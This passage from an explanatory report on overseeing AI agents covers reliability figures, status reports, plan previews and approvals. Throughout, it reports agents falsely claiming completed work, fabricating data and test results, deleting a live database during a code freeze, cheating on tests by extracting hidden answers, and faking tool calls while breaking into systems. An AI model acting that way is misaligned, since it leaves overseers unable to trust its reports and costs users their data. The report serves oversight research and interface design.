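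Predicting its own failures helps an honest agent know when to stop, but overseers may not want this ability to improve without limit. Barkan and colleagues note that an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection each time an action fails, so it becomes more dangerous if it can predict which actions will fail. The same self-knowledge would help a model trying to evade its monitors choose when to act.

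### "Can do" at what reliability?

A statement that a system can do a task is incomplete without a success rate. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds with a given probability. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would take, and the model may finish much sooner. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours for 50% success. This is a lower bound because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave about 3 hours for 80% success.

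"Can do two days' work" and "can do a morning's work" are therefore both fair descriptions of the same model. The first is true if the buyer accepts a 50% success rate, but many overseers would not accept even 80%.

METR fits a curve in which the odds of success rise by a constant factor each time the task length halves. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 3 hours. Extending the curve gives 95% success (odds of 19 to 1) at about 27 minutes and 99% at about four minutes. These last two times are extrapolations, not measurements, and if the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and both times are shorter. But they give an idea of how much shorter tasks must be when the work has to be right nearly every time. Stronger models have come out since, and a buyer should ask for more than the 50% figure for those too.

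A time horizon is also fixed. It is an average over METR's tasks, which may have little in common with tonight's database, and overseers can't tell from it that half the login dates are blank.

### Past results, and what an update does to them

The company's own records are a better guide to its work. If jobs the agent rated 90% likely to succeed have succeeded 65% of the time, the software can show the engineer 65% instead. This corrects for the agent's overconfidence without the agent having to learn anything, as long as it gives harder jobs lower ratings.

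A record has to be long before it proves much. Suppose the agent has finished 300 jobs without a serious error. An agent that fails one job in a hundred would do that about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is below one in a thousand. Even this assumes that the next job is like the earlier ones and that the agent runs in the same mode. If a person approved every batch in those 300 jobs, the record reflects the work of both the agent and the person, and it doesn't show what the agent will do with approvals off.

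An update weakens the record further. The Asiana captain had flown the Airbus A320 for more than five years before he started on the 777. He thought the 777's low-speed protection worked much as the Airbus's did, but his experience was with a different aircraft. Users of an AI system can end up in the same position overnight, when the developer replaces the model but keeps the same name on the screen.

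The display should therefore show how many of the recorded jobs the current version did, and in which mode. Before a new version of a software agent goes live, the company can also rerun old jobs on it in rehearsal mode, using copies of the data. If the new version would have deleted an account that the old one kept, the engineer can look at that account before anyone loses it. Reruns can only cover the kinds of job the company has already had, so they can't test the new version on accounts from the next company it buys.

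## How the task stands and how well it is going

According to the seventh line of its report, the deletion agent had deleted 10,000 of 38,000 accounts by 1:50 a.m., had failed in 12 further attempts, and expected to finish at 4:10 a.m. An engineer in a hurry might read only this line. But she also needs to know what evidence supports each number, because in several experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents reported work they had not done.

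### The parts of a status report

A full status report has five parts, and each needs evidence from somewhere other than the agent.

| Part | In the deletion job | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Delete every account inactive for 24 months | The engineer's written order |
| Steps done | 10,000 accounts deleted | The database's own log |
| Steps left | 28,000 accounts | The target list, minus the accounts in the log |
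| Errors met | 12 deletions refused | Error messages from the database |
| Departures from instructions | None | The log, compared with the order |

Reports should restate the assigned task, because an agent that has drifted to a different task can still report accurate progress on it. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, propose that a person define the scope, objectives and success criteria before an agent starts, which provides a baseline for later reports.

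Progress is how much of the work is done, and performance is how well the agent is doing it. The agent has processed 26% of the accounts in 50 minutes, or 200 a minute, and its estimated finishing time assumes this speed will last. But in its third line, the agent forecasts a backup at 03:00 that will slow the database. At that point 14,000 accounts will still be left, so if the speed halves, the job will end at 05:20.

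An error count covers only the errors that software recognised, so it can make performance look better than it is. The agent's 12 failures in about 10,000 attempts are only the deletions that the database rejected. The agent estimates that 3% of the accounts it counts as inactive are actually active, so it has probably deleted about 300 active accounts, and the database recorded all of those deletions as successes.

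A report can also mislead by omission. *AgentDecept* (2026), a set of tests of agents under pressure, describes a Spotify task in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to make some additions and removals. It made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. A reader could find the gap only by comparing the report with the original request. A fixed "steps left" field, which software fills in from the request, would have exposed it.

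### How an agent comes to report success wrongly

An agent may misread what a tool returns. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool return something unusable every time. When the tool's reply carried the status "error", Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the study, never misreported the result under the standard prompt. When the reply carried the status "ok" but had "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, 45.3% of the answers were what Sethi and colleagues call dishonest, meaning that they invented a value, passed on an unusable value as real, or refused and gave a false reason. The label doesn't imply intent, and "careless" might fit many of these cases better. Tool builders can do much to fix the problem by making tools return an error when they fail.

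An agent may also check something other than what it was given. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a model a file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation only, that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of verifying the written one.

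Sometimes an agent does an easier task and reports that it did the original one. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents had to extract figures from a particular document marked "final" or "official". Some took figures from another available file and presented them as if they came from the requested document.

Training can encourage all of this. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Suppose a grader gives one point for a finished task and nothing for an admission of failure, and catches one false claim in five. An agent that has failed then averages 0.8 points by claiming success and zero by admitting failure. A four-point penalty for each caught claim would make the two averages equal (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0), so honesty scores higher only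 if the penalty is larger than that.

OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. (The section on whether a system's reports are true also covers training models to admit misconduct.) In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so this result doesn't show that it was useless.

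### How often agents misreport

Smyth and colleagues ran agents on five jobs that each required reviewing many files, such as a security audit of a billing service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used records from two existing sets of tests, one on customer service and one on personal apps, to compare what agents claimed with the recorded outcomes. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed models a tool failure and scored their replies. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studied assistants that had no tools and so could not act on any request.

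| Study | Task | Models | False or misleading reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviewing files | 12, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% of incomplete reviews |
| Advani | Airline and retail service | 8, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 45–48% of failed tasks |
| Advani | Telecom service | The same 8 | 3% of failed tasks |
| Advani | Personal apps | 4 older ones, including GPT-4o | 75.8% of failed tasks with a stated outcome |
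| Zhu and colleagues | Replying after a tool failure | 6, including Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.8% of replies |
| Sethi and colleagues | Replying after an unusable result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% of replies |
| *Empty Commitments* | Requests for action, without tools | 4 open-weight models | 8.7% of replies |

These rates have different denominators, so they can't be ranked against one another. An overseer who receives a claim of success wants to know how often such claims are false, and none of the rates in the table measures that. Advani's customer-service records allow a rough estimate. They include 616 false claims of success and 8,146 tasks that succeeded, so at least 7% of the claims of success were false, even if agents claimed success on every task that succeeded. In the file reviews, agents falsely claimed a complete review 409 times and opened every file 366 times, so at least 53% of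 the claims of a complete review were false.

The file reviews tested recent models against a lenient standard, which counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its helpers. All the files together fit in each model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to describe how it had scoped its review. The agent still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, and it disclosed the gap in about a fifth of those runs. Among incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim and usually didn't mention the gap.

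Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but anyone reading their honest reports would at least know to look further.

Evidence suggests that false claims of completion often come from agents that have done little or none of the work. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found something similar with agents controlling simulated bodies. For the ten models it examined most closely, 65–88% of false reports of success came when measured progress was zero.

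The rates may well be lower in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed their jobs to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against generalising the rates to other tasks. In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, false claims reached 85% when the prompt forced a choice between answers, but were near zero when it was neutral. Their 22.8% figure therefore depends heavily on how many of the test prompts applied pressure. Real users also apply pressure, but nobody knows in what share of their prompts.

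Misleading reports can become less common overall even as their share among incomplete reviews rises. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to split each review among helper agents, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so misleading reports fell from about 46% of all reviews to about 30%. An overseer would be better off with delegation, provided she did not simply trust the reports she still received.

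Two simple changes to the prompt greatly reduced false or dishonest answers. Zhu and colleagues required each reply to contain four fields, for status, evidence, limitation and next action, and false claims fell from 22.8% to 0.8%. A general instruction to be transparent worked less well in the same test, leaving false claims at 9.3%. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence that made the model write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Both changes made the model fill in a field where failure was an acceptable answer. Zhu and colleagues tested the fields only on tools that had failed, so their result doesn't show whether the same fields would make a model deny work it had done.

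### The Replit database

Replit is a service whose AI agent builds software from requests in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs, tried it and wrote about the experience in a blog post and then in daily posts on X, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

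TechTarget quotes a post from 17 July, the eighth day, in which Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and "lying about our unit test". A unit test is a small automatic check that one piece of code works, so a false report about it would hide the errors the test is meant to catch.

The next day he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. According to Tom's Hardware, he then asked the agent whether it had done so without permission during a "code and action freeze". In screenshots he posted, the agent reported that it had, but only after he had found the damage and asked.

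The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion was permanent. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but that the rollback then worked. Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually. In both accounts the data was recoverable, so the agent was wrong. Its claim also contradicted Replit's public quick-start guide, which The Stack points out described a rollback that covers database changes.

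Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The claims about fake data and test results rest on Lemkin's posts. The agent's confession is weak evidence of what happened, because a model asked to explain its actions generates new text instead of retrieving a record of them. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had made up its answer about the rollback or lacked information about the option.

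The agent's reports made the code look better than it was and the damage look worse. Overstating the damage could have been the more harmful error if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up on his data. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollbacks and add a planning-only mode. These sensible measures prevent or undo damage, but none of them makes the agent's reports more accurate.

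### "Done" depends on the scoring rule

Even with a full record of what an agent did, someone has to decide what counts as finishing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

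METR then calculated the model's 50% time horizon, in human working time, under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 6 properly, fails 6 and cheats on 8. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheated tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task length at which the rate crosses 50% therefore depends on how cheating is counted.

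METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. Leaving out the cheated attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR judged from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

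An overseer faces the same choice with any completed task. If she needs working code, she should count cheating as failure, because a program that copies the expected answers will not work on new inputs. But if she only told the agent to "make the tests pass", it may have done exactly what she asked. Similarly, the deletion agent could reduce the number of inactive accounts to zero by changing every login date to today. METR thinks the wording of task instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so her instructions should state both the result she wants and which methods are off limits.

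### Checks that the agent cannot edit

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's work verifiable when evidence outside the model's own account can establish whether the work succeeded, whether it complied with policy and what important side effects it had. Asking the same model whether it thinks it succeeded does not provide such evidence.

Independent tests are the usual evidence that software works. The agent should not be able to change them, and preferably should not see them, or it can write code that does nothing but pass them. Hiding tests from a capable agent is hard, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Replit's agent could not have misled Lemkin about a test that he ran himself. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, which is why the invoicing agent's tests did not reveal the charity exemption. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*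 (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it passed its unit tests.

A log shows what the agent did, provided that the agent's operating environment writes it, as Cheng and colleagues recommend. Smyth and colleagues could detect false claims because they had a record of every file the agents opened. In the personal-app tests, Advani found that agents that falsely claimed success had typically looked things up repeatedly and changed nothing. If an agent claims to have cancelled an order but the log contains no command that changes anything, software can reject the claim without understanding the task.

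A log can show that text reached the model, but not that the model took it in. In the file reviews, the agent failed to report a planted defect about 17% of the time even when all the evidence for it had reached the agent. Logs are also of little use if the agent can forge them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a test, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

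Comparing the system's state before and after the work catches effects that nobody asked for. Robot researchers do this routinely. *From Language to Action* (2026), for example, compares the model's own assessment of what it had achieved with the actual state of the simulated world. For the deletion job, counting accounts is too crude because new sign-ups during the night could mask wrongful deletions. The company should save a list of account numbers at 01:00 and compare it with the accounts that remain afterwards, and do the same for shared folders.

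This comparison misses anything outside the snapshot, such as an email the agent sent. It also misses forbidden steps that lead to a correct result. For example, an agent that issues the right refund without checking the customer's identity still leaves the database in the correct state. Advani describes work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes.

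Advani had five language models read the customer-service records, with several prompts, and judge whether each task was done. None did much better than chance at separating false successes from real ones. The best scored an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The models tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of completion. If staff could review only a tenth of the runs, the best model would direct them to 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier based on word patterns would find 72%. Half of the classifier's alarms would be false, though, and it did much worse when Advani moved it from airline tasks to retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier could help staff decide which runs to check, but it can't certify that any of them succeeded.

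With these checks in place, the engineer's screen could show the source of each claim. It could show that 10,000 accounts were deleted, according to the database log, and that all of them were on the target list, according to the comparison with the 01:00 list. It would list the number belonging to paying customers as "not checked" until somebody compared the deleted accounts with the billing records, which the agent has never had access to.

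## What the system will do next, and whom it will affect

Checking the agent's work after it finishes is too late to save deleted accounts that it cannot restore. At 1:50 a.m., the engineer can still save the 2,100 accounts from the acquired company. In the eighth line of its report, the agent states that it will delete these accounts next and that 340 of them own folders that other customers use.

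### The parts of a projection

With the goal added, the agent's projection for this batch has five parts.

| Part | The next batch | What the engineer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, as the agent understands it | Remove the data of people who are no longer customers | Paying customers should not be in the batch |
| Planned actions | Delete the 2,100 accounts from the acquired company, then the other 25,900 | The least certain accounts come first |
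| Predicted outcome | All 2,100 gone for good by about 2 a.m. | She has ten minutes to decide |
| Uncertainty | At 70% confidence, about 630 of them are still active | Far too many to delete |
| Effects on others | Customers who use the 340 owners' folders lose their files | Nobody has warned them |

The 03:00 backup is not in the table, because the agent expects it but does not cause it.

A predicted outcome is easier to judge next to an alternative. If the agent skips this batch and carries on with the others, the company keeps 2,100 accounts for another day, which uses a little storage. Software can work out the results of waiting, skipping or trying a smaller batch, and show them beside the result of going ahead.

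### What a stated goal reveals

The same list of steps can serve several goals. Syed and colleagues give an example of a misread instruction in which an agent deletes active files that match "old". Suppose the agent had been asked to clear out old files and had reported a plan to find files matching "old" and delete them. A person who takes "old" to mean "no longer in use" would see nothing wrong with that plan. If the agent also had to state when the job counts as finished, it might write "when no file name contains the word old", which would make the mistake obvious.

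Knowing the goal also helps the overseer predict what the agent will do if its plan fails, because agents with different goals can start with the same plan. Suppose an agent plans to book the 8:00 a.m. flight to Amsterdam for someone with a meeting at noon, and the flight is full. An agent whose goal is to get her to the meeting will look for a train or a flight the night before, but one whose goal is to buy a ticket for that day may book the 3:00 p.m. flight.

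A goal line is useless if it only repeats the instruction. It should give a test for success, list what the system must leave untouched and name the conditions for stopping. It can also list the choices the instruction left open.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a side panel that lists such choices while an agent works. For a tool that assigns dishes to guests at a shared meal, for example, the panel might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with the panel and one without. The panel helped them notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. With the panel, participants spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's tab, compared with 35% without it. But they reported more mental work with the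 panel, partly because they had to relate its suggestions to what the agent was doing.

### Three ways to make a projection

A route planner treats a map as a network of points and links. Each link has a value, such as travel time, and the planner searches for the route with the lowest total. It can draw this route on the map, so an overseer can see at once if it crosses an airfield.

The line doesn't show the outcome, though. Suppose a drone has to drop a package six kilometres away and fly back. It flies at 15 metres a second through the air, and its battery lasts 20 minutes. Against a wind of 5 metres a second, the outward flight takes 10 minutes. The return, with the wind behind it, takes 5, leaving a quarter of the battery. Against a wind of 9 metres a second, the outward flight takes almost 17 minutes and the return just over 4, so the battery runs out shortly before the drone gets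 home. Both flights look the same on the map. The display therefore also needs to show the predicted battery level at landing, for both the likely wind and the worst wind in the forecast.

Some agents, called belief-desire-intention agents, store their beliefs, desires and intentions as separate entries that other software can read. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it should bring about, and intentions are the desires it is acting on now. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) describes such a drone, which retrieves objects. Its designer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. Three plans take the drone to its destination by different paths, as long as its sensor and engine work. If the sensor fails, a fourth plan sends it back to base. If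 the engine fails, a fifth makes it land and park, and a separate rule then has it send its position to a human teammate.

An overseer can read all these fallback plans before take-off. Archibald and colleagues also used software to check all 44 states their model could reach. They showed that whenever the drone believes it has parked, it takes on the task of sending its position, but not that the message arrives or that the drone has in fact parked. The method also requires a designer to foresee every situation, which is feasible for a drone with two possible faults but hardly feasible for an agent that answers customers' emails.

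A language-model agent can write a new plan for each task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its lead agent writes a list of steps and assigns each to a helper agent. The user can edit the steps or ask for a different plan, and the agent starts work only after she accepts a plan.

Plain language makes such a plan easy to read, but it leaves a lot undecided. In three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had just two steps. One of their examples is a request for a table of the latest papers on computer-using agents. The plan was to search for papers with a given keyword and then put them in a table with given columns. A user who accepts it has approved the keyword and the columns, but not what counts as "latest". (The plan may also differ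 from the reasoning that actually drives the agent, which the next section covers.)

### Where a plan preview fails

A plan depends on guesses about what the tools will return, so it often changes. In a set of web puzzles, Magentic-UI wrote a new plan in 52.9% of tasks. It asks the user to approve each new plan, which is right because the earlier approval was for a plan the agent is no longer following. Progress figures can also change sharply when the plan changes. The software that Archibald and colleagues describe measures progress by the agent's position in its current plan. An agent on the third of four items is at 75%, but if that action fails and the agent switches to the second item of a five-item plan, it drops to 40%.

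A good plan can also fail because of one wrong detail in a command. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined 717 cases in which the plan had the highest quality rating. The agent still produced the wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but gave a wrong value, such as the wrong date for a booking. In most of the others, it could not produce a valid action.

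Showing the user every command doesn't solve this if she can't tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some products show the exact changes, but mainly for file edits. For a database, a useful prompt would show how many records the command would delete and give a few examples.

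Even clear commands can do harm in combination. An agent may have permission to export a customer list and permission to email files to a supplier, but not to send customers' addresses to the supplier. A person who approves the two actions an hour apart may not connect them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a proposed action to earlier ones by their combined consequences, instead of listing them in chronological order.

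People also stop reading the prompts they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had automatic approval, which some users switch on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers deliberately wearing users down with prompts or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

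Explanations also take time to read. Several software practitioners interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning their agents displayed or gave up reading it. One felt that following the reasoning closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

### One plan with ten steps

Suppose the engineer stops the deletion agent at 1:50, and the company asks for a safer plan for the remaining 28,000 accounts. The agent proposes this one the next evening.

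1. Copy the current account list and the acquired company's old login records.
2. Select accounts with no login for 24 months.
3. Take accounts that the law requires the company to keep off the list.
4. Take accounts with recent payments off the list, using the billing records.
5. Copy shared folders to the customers who still use them.
6. Save the final list.
7. Block logins to the accounts on it.
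8. Move those accounts to a holding area.
9. Permanently delete everything in the holding area.
10. Write a report.

The company can undo every step of the plan except step 9, which deletes customers. The engineer reads the plan at six and approves it. At ten the agent requests recent payments from the billing system, and a fault makes the system return an empty result. The agent takes this to mean that nobody has paid, so it leaves every paying customer on the deletion list. The plan hasn't changed, so her approval still stands, and the agent deletes those customers at step 9.

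If she has to approve step 9 separately, the software can show her facts that did not exist at six. The prompt might read "Permanently delete 27,400 accounts; 600 taken off the list for legal reasons, 0 for payments," and the zero should make her suspicious.

Reviewing only step 9 has the opposite weakness. If the agent misunderstood who counts as a customer, the numbers may look normal, and she would have been more likely to notice the mistake in the stated goal at six. Suppose that 10 of 100 such jobs start with a mistaken plan and 10 others go wrong later. Suppose also that reading the plan catches 6 of the mistaken plans and none of the later errors, while reviewing step 9 catches 3 of the mistaken plans and 7 of the later errors.

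| What she reviews | Mistaken plans missed | Later errors missed | Jobs that end in wrongful deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Step 9 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Both | About 3 | 3 | About 6 |

The rates are invented, and the last row is probably optimistic, since a mistake she misses once is likely to be subtle. But two reviews that catch different errors are more useful than ten of the same kind. If she had to approve all ten steps, nine of the prompts would be for steps she could undo later, and she would soon start approving them without reading them.

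Her approval of step 9 should apply only to the list she saw, so the software should ask again if the list changes. It also needs a way to recognise irreversible steps. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe", because the button could be labelled "Next" or "Delete". In that case a language model decides whether to ask the user. The model can be wrong, so it would be safer for the software behind the button to enforce the approval.

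*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever the task permits. The company could leave the accounts in the holding area for 30 days before step 9. A paying customer who can't log in will probably phone, and staff can restore the account. Being locked out on payday would still harm the customer, but the delay would probably save more accounts than a better prompt, because the company would have a month to find a mistake that the engineer missed in one minute.

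### What people catch when they review plans

He and colleagues recruited 347 people online to supervise an agent through six everyday tasks in a simulation, and kept 248 for the analysis. The agent used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old by 2025. One group could not intervene. Another could edit the plan before the agent started, a third could correct or replace each action, and a fourth could do both. The agent's initial plans for three of the six tasks were flawed.

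| Task | Initial plan | Correct results: no involvement | Edit plan | Review actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
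| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. Plan editing helped with the currency task, where the initial plan put two transactions into one step although the agent could carry out only one action per step. But most people who could edit that plan still failed to fix it. Editing also made good plans worse, and it significantly lowered the success rate in the alarm task. Reviewing actions clearly helped only with the trip, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. He and colleagues conclude that involvement during execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning, but a clear gain in only one of six tasks is weak evidence for that.

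Involvement didn't teach people when to trust the agent, either. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to give a correct result. That trust was fairly reasonable for the credit card plan, which worked about three times in four despite its flaw, but not for the currency plan, which never worked in their groups. The plans were neatly laid out and covered most of what the task required, which He and colleagues suggest made them convincing. Participants with more to review also reported a higher mental load and less confidence.

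Magentic-UI lets users return to an AI agent's plan after the agent has started. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people use it to run three jobs at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing aquarium passes with day tickets. Participants often edited the plans to add their own preferences, and they changed course midway with mixed success. Four wanted to approve payments, and six saw no need to approve adding items to the cart. Some wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it.

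Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) quote the same participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and report their results. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe collections and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

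They then tried other ways to present finished work, with 12 people in each study. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who wrongly accepted an answer often said the process looked reasonable. The final design, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. People who missed an error when using it were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a good reason not to judge such displays by how much users like them.

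Magentic-UI's success rate on 162 difficult questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a second language model played the user, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for every question, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The test therefore doesn't show that ordinary users could give advice this useful.

Two studies offer some evidence on when to ask people for approval. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote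 four rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. The rules group had only 16 people, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 40 points. Eighteen actions are also too few to tire anyone, so approving each action would probably work less well in a session with hundreds.

### The people who did not give the order

The engineer can approve a deletion, but other people lose the files. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person or institution that delegates a task from the people the task affects, who may have no part in running the system. A projection written only for the engineer would leave these people out.

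Of the people affected, colleagues are the easiest to include. Suppose the finance team runs a monthly report at 02:30, using records that the agent plans to delete at 02:00. Each plan looks fine on its own, but software can find the conflict by listing the data each task reads or changes and looking for overlaps. The finance team needs to know early enough before 02:00 to move the report or object to the deletion.

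The system should report the total demand on a shared resource as well as list each use. Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second, and the agent uses 300, the finance report 600 and customers 200. Each is below the limit, but together they exceed it by 100. If two agents notice the overload and both wait ten minutes, they will overload the database again when they resume, so somebody has to keep a common schedule.

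Other people's reactions can also make a prediction wrong. If a navigation app sends 500 drivers down a side street to save five minutes, the street fills up and the drivers save no time. The residents get the traffic even if they don't use the app.

Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, argue that information in a team has to flow both ways, because a machine also needs to understand its teammates' tasks, intentions and circumstances. They advise designers to work out early what each member needs to know, and to give people enough notice and background before a machine hands over control. They also note that machines are worse than people at recognising when someone needs information but hasn't asked for it. This is practitioners' advice rather than an experimental result, but it is a good argument for fixed rules about whom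 to notify. The company could require the agent to message the owner of any data that a task will delete, whether or not the agent thinks the owner would care.

Customers, unlike colleagues, never agreed to work with the agent and may not know it exists. If each of the 340 folder owners shares files with four other people, the next batch could affect 1,360 customers on top of the 2,100 account holders. Zhu and Cai argue that affected people need their own channels for notice, objection and remedy. A warning on the engineer's screen at ten to two provides none of these. An email a month earlier would give customers notice, a link in it for keeping the files would let them object, and a backup would make a remedy possible.

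To predict how its actions will affect others, the agent needs to know who uses each resource, what they plan to do with it and how badly losing it would hurt them. It can look up the users in the database and learn some of their plans from calendars and job schedules. The harm from a loss is hardest to estimate, and opening private folders to find out would invade the users' privacy. The agent can count a folder's users and check when each last opened it without reading any files. But it can't tell from this whether the folder holds holiday photographs or the only copy of someone's tax records, so it should report the harm as unknown and leave the folder alone until its users have had a chance to save what they need.

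## Whether a system's reports about itself are true

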